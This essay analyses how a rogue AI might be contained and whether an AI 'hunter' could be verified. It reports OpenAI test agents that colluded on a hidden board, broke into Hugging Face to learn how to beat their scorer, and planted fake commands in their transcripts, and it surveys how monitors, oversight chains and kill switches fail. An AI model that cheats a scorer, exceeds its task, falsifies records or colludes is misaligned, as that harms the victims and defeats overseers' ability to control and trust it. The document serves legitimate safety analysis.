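OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the exercises. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them discovered a shared message board that one agent had set up in the package store. These agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by July 13, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had impossible exercises, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be used in the way the exercise required. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They hoped that Hugging Face's private data would show them how the scorer worked so that they could defeat this check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

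Most agents that knew about the attack joined it. Of the 533 that were active on the board during it and had been there for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined quickly. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They took part because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help other agents.

The agents divided up the work through the board. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE plus a suffix that OpenAI has redacted, sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. A defender who knew about the board and controlled the machine it ran on could have disrupted much of this cooperation by shutting the board down, although the agents also had other channels. Copies of a rogue AI on machines that defenders haven't mapped might have no such weak point,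 especially if each copy could work alone.

### AI analysis or ordinary logs

The business magazine Inc. Russia reports Greenblatt's view that the amount of data made it physically impossible to understand the incident without AI. In their joint report, Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra write that the scale of the data forced the investigators to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, but that these agents were often unreliable.

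The volume of transcripts supports Greenblatt's view. The investigators had about 1,300 of them. These often ran to millions of tokens each, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). Even if they averaged only one million tokens, one person working full-time would need more than 30 years to read them all. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits.

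Their report also gives examples of this unreliability. The AI classifier that sorted the transcripts found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their own records, while earlier estimates with looser criteria came to around 50%. The classifier found fake commands in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed those planted by the agent that started the message board. The broad account does not depend on either number, but an investigator who needed to find every altered record, as a hunter's operators would need to find every copy, could not rely on a tool like this.

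Willison prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis, according to Inc. Russia. He worries that a hostile model might suspect that another model is watching it and try to deceive that model. On July 23, soon after the incident, he wrote that he was puzzled that OpenAI had not noticed such a thorough breach, since he would have expected it to watch its network traffic closely.

The fake commands strengthen his case. An agent's transcript could show one command when the machine had run another, but a log kept by a separate network device would still record where the traffic went. The device has to be out of the agents' reach, however. Towards the end of the period Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents gained administrator access to the package store they had been using to communicate. The volume of network traffic can also be a problem. Martin Alderson, whose commentary Willison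 was discussing, thought OpenAI was probably running a huge number of tests at once, which would have made a few unusual connections harder to spot.

Greenblatt and Willison are mostly talking about different tasks. A simple rule that flagged any connection from a test machine to Hugging Face could have exposed the attack on July 11 without anyone reading an agent's reasoning. But investigators could not have learned from any network log that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, or why hundreds of them agreed to help. Hugging Face combined the two approaches by having a language model read ordinary security records. Willison's worry is more serious for an AI that hunts rogue agents, because its target would be running during the hunt and could plant false evidence.

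### Agents that were not trying to survive

The OpenAI agents were trying to get a passing score, and some with little of their budget left volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help the others. Several crashed or ended their own runs this way. The agents put up some resistance at Hugging Face, where they moved their control channel between public web services and tried on the last day to secure their access. But they were protecting a source of information about the scorer, and the investigators do not describe them as trying to preserve themselves.

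The agents also could not keep running without OpenAI, which could end every run once it knew what was happening. In an incident like this, better monitoring and a quicker phone call would probably help more than an AI built to hunt the agents. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack, though it expects more capable agents to require better methods. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, is more alarmed and calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

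That alarm is easier to understand if we imagine the same intrusion by agents that carried their own weights. Hugging Face took about two and a half days to shut the intruders out. At the pace of the Palisade experiments, the agents could have jumped from one machine to the next about 60 times in that period, if they kept finding suitable targets. Hugging Face could still have cleaned its own servers, but the copies that had already left would have kept running beyond OpenAI's reach.

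## How the hunter itself could be verified

Vermeer requires a hunter AI to remain under human control or to have goals that match what people want. Its operators would need evidence of this before releasing it, and they would probably rely on other AI systems to gather that evidence, as the METR and Redwood investigators did with the transcripts of the July 2026 attack. They would then need a reason to trust those systems too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, compares using one AI to oversee another with the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards.

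### The verification regress

As an argument, the problem has five premises:

1. A hunter that can eradicate a rogue AI is at least as dangerous as the rogue AI.
2. People cannot check such a hunter without help from another AI.
3. An AI that can check the hunter must be about as capable as the hunter.
4. An AI that capable may be dangerous too, so it needs checking in the same way.
5. A check is reliable only if somebody has already verified the checker.

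If all five are true, every checker needs another checker, and nobody can ever verify the hunter. This is the verification regress.

Premise 1 can hold even if the hunter is worse at hacking than the rogue AI, because the hunter would have money, data centres and permission to enter machines. Its owner's good intentions would not make it safe either. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* points out that an owner's goodwill may not guarantee that an AI behaves morally. Premise 2 is plausible because even the transcripts from July were far too long for people to read unaided.

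*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the regress. It describes a tower of AI systems in which each checks the one below. A checker much simpler than the system it checks would miss some of that system's behaviour, so every level has to be a fully general AI, which is as hard to verify as the one below. The underlying difficulty is Rice's theorem (1953), which establishes that no program can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never deleting a customer's files.

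The theorem rules out a universal checker, but the hunter's operators need to verify only one program, and they can design it to be easy to check. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker could verify one fixed system on fixed, finite hardware by going through every possibility, though the search might take far too long. His example is chess, which has about 10^44 positions, far too many for any computer to examine. The mathematics therefore permits answers to the regress, and each of the four main ones rejects a different premise.

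### Why testing is weak evidence

People could test the hunter on a closed network, which is the simplest objection to premise 2, but they cannot rehearse a real hunt in full. The test network would be tiny compared with the internet, and nobody would know in advance which model would escape or how it would hide. Some faults are also too rare to appear in a short rehearsal, like the corrupted copy that probably caused the Xerox worm's crashes.

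Even a perfect test record would leave considerable doubt. If a hunter cleared 1,000 test machines without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a hunt across 10,000 machines would produce about 30 serious mistakes. This calculation assumes that the real machines resemble the test machines, which they may not.

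A hunter could pass every test despite having learned the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was usually at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the AI ignored the coin and still went to the end. A hunter trained on a network where every large model file belonged to a rogue AI might similarly learn to delete large model files.

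The hunter might also behave differently because it recognised the test. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI systems detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. A rehearsal would be fairly easy to recognise if the network was small and no real owners ever complained. Developers could test for deception and remove the models that show it, but Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that this may favour models that are better at hiding it. In simulations, AI monitors also miss some misbehaviour.

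Testing is still worthwhile, because a hunter that fails a rehearsal is unfit for release. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes passing such evaluations as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### A chain of slightly weaker overseers

If a checker can be somewhat weaker than the system it checks, premise 3 is false and the regress can end. The chain would start with an AI simple enough for people to trust. That AI would check a slightly stronger one, which, once trusted, would check the next, until one was strong enough to check the hunter.

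*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would work. In its experiments, language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question for three rounds, and the Guard decides who is right. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a harmful function in a program that still passes its normal tests, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens over five simulated months.

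The researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, while a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The researchers used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, as a rough measure of general capability. This let them estimate how much a gain in that capability improved a model's play in each role.

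The table's last column gives the estimated chance that a whole chain succeeds when the strongest system's general rating is 400 points above the first trusted Guard's.

| Game | Who gains more from greater general capability | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guards | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guards | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdinis | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards | 9.4% |

The chances of successful oversight generally fall as the capability gap widens, although in Debate they level off at about 50%. The Debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

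These percentages already assume the best number of steps for each game. Adding steps makes each check easier, but every check has to succeed. In one example, the strongest system is 500 points more capable than the first Guard and 300 points better at the game. The paper's formula gives a 15% chance of success with one check, 18% with two and 16% with three. A chain can help much more in games that strongly favour the Guard, raising the chance from about 5% to about 95% in some of the paper's calculations. In games that favour the Houdini, a single check is best.

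Backdoor Code is probably the closest of the four games to inspecting a hunter. In that game, greater capability helped the Houdinis more, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no better at deceiving the Guards. The backdoors were also simpler than real ones, and people could often spot them easily.

The exact percentages are weak evidence about today's models, because the study is from April 2025 and the researchers instructed the Houdinis to deceive. They also ran only single rounds of oversight and calculated the results for chains. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that it is too early to rank such methods for AI agents in practical use, and that the evidence for debate is mostly theoretical.

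The main weakness of a chain is that a deceptive system needs to pass only one check to become a trusted overseer, and it can then approve a successor that shares its aims. The success rates are also far too low for a system with a hunter's powers. For comparison, Engels and colleagues note that American nuclear reactors must keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year.

### A checker without goals

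In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead reject premise 4, because they think a very capable checker could be safe if it had no goals of its own. Their "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely things are to be true or to happen, and would take no actions. It would learn from a fixed set of data, so its training would never reward it for changing the world. It would also start afresh with each question, with no memory in which to develop a plan.

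To check another AI's proposed action, the Scientist AI would work out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule. It would then estimate the probability that the action would break the rule under at least one of them, and block the action if that probability was above a set limit.

The Scientist AI would also treat a written claim as evidence that somebody made the claim, and assess separately whether it was true. This could help it deal with false records planted by a rogue AI, and should make it less likely to imitate the human deception in its data.

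The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues offers a mathematical argument that training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. *C* is how many times training could multiply that share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The paper gives reasons to expect both to be small. *R* should be small because a predictor would have to make many coordinated false predictions to cause serious harm, and *C* should be small because training never rewards predictions for their effects. The guarantee depends on both expectations being correct.

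A hunter has to scan networks, enter machines, delete files and respond to what happens next, which a system that only predicts cannot do. Its operators could turn a Scientist AI into a hunter by repeatedly asking it what to do, carrying out the answer and telling it the result. But in 2025 Bengio and colleagues described this loop as a way for people to misuse the system by turning it into an agent. The 2026 safety argument does not cover agents built on top of the predictor.

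The operators could instead have a separate hunter propose each action and the Scientist AI approve or block it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes this arrangement for an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The hunter would remain an untrusted agent, so the safety of the hunt would depend on the Scientist AI recognising every harmful proposal.

That would be difficult on a machine controlled by a rogue AI, which could feed the Scientist AI misleading information. The 2026 argument does not cover deliberately misleading questions or honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. Caution could also leave copies of the rogue AI in place. If the operators tolerated only a 1% risk of harm, the Scientist AI might block deletions on any server that could belong to a hospital.

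Nobody can use a full Scientist AI yet. The 2026 paper sets out what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested adapting existing language models as checkers in the short term. This would bring premise 4 back, because those models learn by imitating people. Bengio and colleagues also conceded that defending humanity against a rogue system might require a safe superintelligent agent, and hoped that a Scientist AI could help researchers find out whether such an agent is possible.

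### Mathematical proof

People may not need an AI to check the hunter if its builders can prove mathematically that it stays within certain limits. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore reject premise 2. An AI could write the program and the proof, however complicated, and a small ordinary program would check the proof. Checking a proof is quick even when finding it is extremely hard. The checker for one proof system, Metamath, is only about 300 lines long, so people can read and verify it themselves.

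The hunter could be "proof-carrying code", a program that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Special hardware would check the proof and block any program without a valid one, including some programs that are safe. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the checker doesn't have to decide whether every possible program meets the specification.

A hunter built today would probably run on a language model, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify easily. They propose using AI to extract what a model has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. A more realistic first step would be to leave the model as it is and prove limits on the harness that carries out its commands. People have already proved properties of an operating-system core, seL4, though it took enormous effort.

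A proof about the harness could cover what the hunter does on its operators' own hardware, but much less of what happens on unknown machines:

| What a proof could establish | What it could not establish |
|---|---|
| The hunter sends commands only to addresses on an approved list. | The machines at those addresses belong to the people who gave permission. |
| It stops sending commands if no signed permission arrives for an hour. | Any programs it has left on other machines also stop. |
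| It deletes only files that match a given description. | The matching files belong to the rogue AI and not to a customer. |
| It records every command before sending it. | The other machine carried out the command and reported the result truthfully. |

Such proofs would be most useful for a hunter that ran in a data centre and sent out commands. If the hunter instead copied itself onto captured machines, the rogue AI could change the clock, the files or the checking program, and the assumptions behind the proof would no longer hold.

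Proofs of the properties in the left-hand column would still be valuable because they would limit how far a faulty or deceptive hunter could go. But the worst mistakes in a hunt could happen within those limits. Bengio and colleagues see incomplete specifications as a general problem for formal proofs of safety, because people cannot list every unacceptable action in advance. Ben Goertzel, who proposed the AI Nanny, is more sceptical. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him as doubting that anyone could prove in advance that a practical general AI would never stray far from its goal, even given reasonable assumptions about physics and the AI's surroundings.

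Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard under which all sufficiently powerful hardware refuses to run programs without proofs. If that standard existed and worked, a rogue AI could not run on such hardware, and there would be little need for a hunter. Until then, the hardware controls would restrain the hunter but not the rogue AI.

### Hunters that check one another

Several hunters could check one another even if nobody had fully verified any of them. This approach rejects premise 5, that a check is reliable only if somebody has verified the checker. Different organisations would build the hunters, and each deletion would need approval from more than one. De Lucia and his co-authors suggested a similar rule for copying the NATO agent.

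The benefit of using several hunters depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose three hunters each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one harmful action in 1,000. But if half of each hunter's misses come from a flaw that all three share, they will all miss about 5% of harmful actions, and the third hunter will add almost nothing.

Shared flaws are likely because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns that AI supervisors built like the agents they watch can inherit the same biases and fail together. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research by Panickssery and others in which a language model recognised its own outputs and rated them more favourably than other models' outputs. Checkers could also fail together if all three relied on a log written by the hunter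 they were checking, since one false entry could fool them all. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists non-independent evidence among the things that can undermine oversight.

Collusion is a more serious problem, because it would be deliberate. Bengio and colleagues argue that AI systems would have a reason to cooperate against people if this helped them achieve their goals, and that copies of the same system are especially likely to do so because they share goals. The July 2026 attack supports this concern, because most of the OpenAI agents that knew about it joined in. But those agents ran on a few models from one developer, so the attack is weaker evidence about hunters from different companies.

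Operators could reduce both problems by using different kinds of checker, such as a second company's model, a fixed program that enforces the list of permitted targets, and a separate record of network traffic. They could also restrict the hunters to communicating through a channel that people can read. The July agents found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not intended, so this restriction would need testing too.

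Requiring every hunter to approve a deletion would slow the hunt. If three hunters each independently blocked 5% of proper deletions, about 14% would be blocked. Requiring only two of the three to approve would avoid most of these delays, but two colluding hunters could then approve anything. The hunters should probably be able to block one another's actions but not delete one another. Otherwise a rogue AI could trick one hunter into deleting another, as could have happened in the NATO scenario.

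### The updating dilemma

Even a hunter that passed every check would need to be verified again after each update, because an update can introduce mistakes or new behaviour. Its detector needs updates to keep recognising new models and new ways of hiding. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, so a detector left unchanged for a year could face freely available models more capable than any that existed when its builders tested it.

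Gumbau Mezquita proves that when AI systems can modify themselves without restriction, no program can always work out from a system's current safety whether it will still be safe after its next change. If a hunter's operators check it only after a change, the new version may act before they have verified it. They can prevent this by keeping the old version running while they check the new one, although the old version may miss the newest copies of the rogue AI.

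The proof applies to unrestricted changes, but many updates would be much smaller. Adding the fingerprint of a new model file to a list leaves the program itself unchanged, so the builders could prove once that the hunter stays within its limits whatever the list contains. A retrained language model is harder to verify because its behaviour could change in ways unrelated to the purpose of the update. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* recommends matched comparisons to find out whether oversight still works after a revision. Operators could give the old and new versions of the hunter the same cases and examine every difference, but this would only reveal changes that those cases triggered.

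Frequent updates also make small risks add up faster. Engels and colleagues provide a formula for repeated oversight in which one failure causes a permanent loss of control. If each check has an independent 1% chance of such a failure, the chance of still having control falls to half after 69 checks. With one check per update, that takes about 16 months if updates are weekly and almost six years if they are monthly, but monthly updates leave the detector out of date for longer. A guardian AI would face this trade-off for as long as it ran.

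Separating detection from action would ease the dilemma. The operators could update the detector often but give it no power to act, and they could keep the part that deletes files simple and rarely change it. A bad detector update could still cause the deleting part to act on the wrong machines. The operators could limit the damage by capping how many machines it can act on per hour and having it isolate suspected copies before deleting them.

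The hunter's updates are another target. A rogue AI that could not defeat the hunter directly might break into the developer's systems and send the hunter a false update. Digital signatures would stop a forged update, but not a harmful one that the developer had signed without noticing the tampering. The team that prepares the updates would therefore need protection as strong as the hunter's.

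## Containment by people with narrow tools

A hunter would be hard to verify largely because of the freedom it would need to do its job. A narrow tool does one bounded task, such as cancelling a password or disconnecting a server, and has no goals beyond it. People can test such a tool more thoroughly than a hunter, and its mistakes are usually easier to undo. If people could contain a rogue AI with such tools, they could avoid building a hunter.

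### Drexler's argument for bounded services

Drexler (2019) makes the broadest argument that defenders can manage without a powerful agent of their own, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He describes very advanced AI as a growing collection of services and rejects the assumption that it has to be an agent pursuing goals in the world. A translation service, for example, could draw on superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology and still only translate text. Developing new services is also a service, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task.

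His argument about rogue agents has four steps:

1. Developers can provide very advanced capabilities as bounded services under human direction.
2. They will do this, or easily could, before anyone builds an equally capable agent with broad goals.
3. Defenders can therefore use the services to strengthen security while no such agent is there to oppose them.
4. Defences prepared in this way can constrain a dangerous agent that appears later.

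Drexler thinks AI services could help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. But he sees little reason for people to hand over strategic decisions to AI, since quality matters more than speed in those decisions. Speed matters more in tactical actions, which AI can carry out. For example, people could decide before an outbreak which signs would justify disconnecting a server, and a simple program could then disconnect any server that shows them within a second. This partly answers Kott's argument that people are too slow for cyber-defence, though only for situations that somebody has foreseen.

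Step 2 now looks doubtful. By the summer of 2026, companies were running capable agents on a large scale, and some had broken into other companies' systems through ordinary weaknesses. Defenders had useful services too, such as the model that analysed Hugging Face's logs, but they had not had a long, unopposed period to prepare. Step 3 also depends on people using whatever time they have. The 175,000 publicly reachable Ollama servers suggest that many owners have not taken even the simplest precautions.

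The argument depends only partly on that order of events, because an escaped AI still needs accounts, hardware and connections, and people control most of these. Taking one of them away may be enough to contain it, however clever it is.

### Cancelling credentials and stopping processes

Companies already sell products for stopping their customers' agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs to reach other systems. MuleSoft claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

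That claim is plausible for credentials, because the system that receives a cancelled password can reject it whatever the agent says. But a company can cancel only the credentials it controls. If an agent has stolen passwords from 50 organisations, all 50 have to cancel them. A copy of the agent that has its own weights on a hijacked server also doesn't need a password to keep running.

OpenAI overhauled its procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the longer term, OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

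The 30-minute rule is useful because uncertainty leads to a pause. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the alarm seems to have gone unanswered over a weekend. But half an hour is a long time for a fast agent. On the busiest day of the July attack, the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds, which would allow about 160 actions before the deadline. The quickest agents in the Palisade experiments made a working copy in about half an hour.

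Automatic shutdown would remove that delay, and false alarms would probably do less harm at OpenAI than at most companies. A false alarm there would interrupt one of OpenAI's own tests, but it could disconnect paying customers at a company like Hugging Face.

The monitor still has to detect the problem. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made that comparison already knowing what the attack looked like. Anthropic has tested its own monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each 10 times. According to Axios, the monitors missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight of them every time. Those figures imply that the monitors would catch between 23% and 47% of the attacks in a single trial, on average. METR also spent three weeks attacking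 Anthropic's system and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

### Withholding compute

Even a copy that needs no passwords cannot run without hardware. Cloud companies could make hardware harder to obtain by checking their customers' identities. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train certain large AI models.

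Identity checks on cloud customers would make it harder for a rogue AI to open accounts under invented names, and would give investigators a person to contact. But they are poorly suited to this threat. Running a copy of a model takes far less compute than training one, so a rogue AI renting one or two GPUs would look like any of thousands of small businesses. It could also avoid the checks by taking over a server that a legitimate customer has already rented.

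Chips that need authorisation would go further. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would stop working without a valid "operating license". Axios notes that versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank considers them too weak to withstand sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also thinks the countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate to include the mechanism in all the most advanced ones.

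Chip licences that expire unless renewed are one of the few tools that could stop copies of a rogue AI that nobody has found. If a licence had to be renewed every week, a hidden copy would stop when the renewal did not arrive. But it would be hard to decide whose licence to withhold. A rogue AI on a hospital's server would be using a chip that the hospital has every right to run, so the licence would be renewed as usual. The authorities could stop every chip of a given type, but that would stop all the legitimate work running on those chips. Older chips without the mechanism would also remain available.

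### Cutting connections

Network isolation is usually the quickest way to contain a known copy. Responders block the machine's traffic but leave it switched on so that investigators can examine its memory. They can do the same to part of a company's network or to a whole data centre. The copy may keep running and may damage files on the machine, but it can no longer spread or receive outside help.

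If the copies are on unknown machines around the world, isolation would have to be much broader. In the same study that proposed the hunter/killer AI, Vermeer examines three ways the United States might shut down the global internet.

The first tool is routing. The internet consists of many separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If all the large backbone companies withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. A newer, more secure version of the protocol uses certificates that depend on five regional registries. Somebody who controlled those registries could invalidate routes, but few networks have adopted it.

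The second is the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Shutting them down would have no immediate effect because other servers store the information. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after about a day.

The third method is to physically disable internet infrastructure. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 exchange points, and undersea cables carry about 99% of traffic between continents. Vermeer thinks disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and the main groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic.

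| Target | What the United States would have to do | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Control nearly all the backbone companies at the same moment, most of them probably foreign | Routes through smaller and private networks, which a capable AI might set up itself |
| Domain names | Control 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan | Any connection that uses a numerical address |
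| Exchange points and cables | Disconnect equipment in many countries, probably with their help | Satellites, private links and connections within countries |

Vermeer considers the domain name system the most practical target, but losing it would probably hurt people much more than it would hurt a rogue AI. People need names because they cannot remember numerical addresses, which a program can store. Physical disconnection would do more to slow an AI, but Vermeer thinks that disconnecting the whole internet in any useful time is impossible.

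All three methods would cause great economic harm and disrupt services such as public safety and industrial control. They would also leave the copies in place, and people would have to remove them without the internet to coordinate the work. Vermeer recognises that cutting power to a particular data centre or region would be better if authorities knew where the target was, so the argument for a global shutdown is strongest when they have little idea of its location.

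Vermeer's most drastic option is the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Even then, a metal-clad building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. The power grid would be more exposed, so people could lose electricity while the rogue AI survived in a shielded building. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

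### What police clean-ups have achieved

Police have already removed malicious software from large numbers of computers without releasing anything like a hunter AI. The four operations below used narrow commands that people chose in advance. The counts come from the US Justice Department.

| Operation | Machines | How police removed the software | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2021 | More than 1.6 million infected between April 2020 and January 2021 | Police took over its servers and sent an update that made it uninstall itself in April | Criminal investigations in several countries |
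| Web shells on Microsoft Exchange servers, 2021 | Hundreds in the United States | The FBI sent a delete command through the web shells | A search warrant from a federal court in Texas |
| Qakbot, 2023 | More than 700,000, including over 200,000 in the United States | The FBI redirected its traffic to police servers, which sent an uninstaller | Warrants from a federal court in California, and action by partner countries |
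| PlugX, 2024–2025 | About 4,258 in the United States | The FBI and French police used a self-delete command built into the program | Nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania |

A web shell is a small file that lets an intruder send commands to a server through a web address. In that operation, the FBI copied each shell as evidence and then sent the server a command to delete it. The FBI did not repair the flaw that had let the intruders in or look for other malicious software.

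A 2016 change to the federal rules of criminal procedure lets American courts authorise this kind of work. In certain hacking investigations, one judge can now issue a warrant for remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. The FBI did not need each owner's consent, which would be important for neglected servers whose owners never answer. The warrant does not give the FBI authority over machines abroad, so an international clean-up still depends on other governments.

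These operations are good evidence that people can clean up many machines quickly and lawfully, with less risk than a counter-worm would pose. They are weaker evidence about a rogue AI, because all four programs were built to take commands from their operators. Emotet and Qakbot contacted servers for instructions, the web shells waited for commands, and PlugX had a command for deleting itself. The police had to gain control of the channel that carried these commands, but they did not have to outwit the software.

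A self-directed AI may have no such channel, because each copy could work alone. If the copies did exchange messages, police might read or block them, but a copy could ignore an order to delete itself. The police method would work much better against Symantec's attack agent, which had human operators and relied on other people's models.

Removal also did not always last. Emotet returned in November 2021 and Qakbot in December 2023 because some of the people behind them were still free and could rebuild their networks. An open-weight model could similarly return after removal if anyone can still download it.

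### Conficker, contained but never eradicated

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, is a better precedent for software that defenders can't command. Its creators signed their instructions with a digital key, so nobody else could command it to uninstall itself.

Each day, the Conficker worm generated a list of 250 internet addresses where it might look for instructions. A group of companies, researchers and internet registries worked out the lists in advance and registered or blocked the addresses first. Conficker's creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group persuaded the registries for more than 100 country and other top-level domains to help block them. The creators also added a way for infected machines to pass updates directly to one another, so the group never cut the machines off completely.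 Still, the creators made little use of the huge network they had built, and eventually abandoned it.

Six years after the group began redirecting the worm's traffic, nearly a million machines were still infected, according to a 2015 study by Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten. The study found that national centres set up to help owners clean their computers had no visible effect on the rate of removal. Most owners probably had little reason to act, because the abandoned worm did not cause them much trouble.

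Containment worked because the remaining copies of Conficker could do little without new instructions. Leaving copies of a rogue AI in place would be riskier, because it might be able to form a new plan by itself. But hardware owners would also find those copies harder to overlook, since a large model occupies a GPU that somebody is paying for, while a worm uses almost no computing power.

If nobody hunts the remaining copies, containment has to hold until ordinary clean-up removes them, so the speed of clean-up matters a great deal. Suppose people stopped all further copying, and owners found and cleared half of the remaining infected machines each year. It would take about 10 years for 1,000 copies to fall to one. If GPU owners noticed the copies sooner and cleared half of them each month, it would take about 10 months.

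### Bait and reporting lines

People can influence a self-directed AI agent that reads what they publish, even if police cannot command it. A group of researchers who call themselves the Swarmchasers has used this to find and contact stray agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how one member, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, started from a Reuters report about agents, thought to be OpenAI's, that had used a wiki to trade answers to a timed test. He gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the other agents' odd names and repeated phrases. The group has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

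Its most striking result came in October 2026, when it was following agents that kept requesting information from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. The details they requested were harmless, such as which entrance people use at a zoo. When Amap blocked them, some tried exposed access keys or sent their requests through other websites. The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* gives a total of 2,818 attempts between September 28 and October 8, most of which failed. The group found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main protections.

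After publishing a first report on October 4, the researchers noticed that the agents seemed to have read it. One agent had used the word "fleet", which the researchers had coined for the group, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*. The researchers added text to the report, invisible to human readers, that invited agents to send questions to an inbox. TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!* notes that the invitation contained false claims, including that the service had already helped other agents. Messages began to arrive on October 7. Rowan Howard-Jones, who set up the inbox, found about 10 the next day, according to Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026).

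Some agents answered questions about themselves, but not very reliably. Several said they were Anthropic's Claude, but the researchers analysed their writing and thought this unlikely. A more probable explanation was that the agents had received instructions, written for Anthropic's coding software, to call themselves Claude Code.

The technical evidence was more useful. The researchers traced 17 message inboxes to Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, then acknowledged that the agents came from its tests of other developers' models. It denied that they had deliberately targeted or coordinated against a service, and said it was strengthening its network controls and monitoring. A few volunteers had found the source of the activity, and the company that could stop it had responded, without anyone attacking the agents.

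This doesn't show that bait would work on a rogue AI that was trying to hide, because the Tencent agents were seeking help with a task and had no apparent reason to avoid contact. A more cautious agent might ignore the invitation or use it to mislead the researchers. The Tencent agents also appear to have read the report, which supports Bengio's concern that a rogue AI could learn from published defences.

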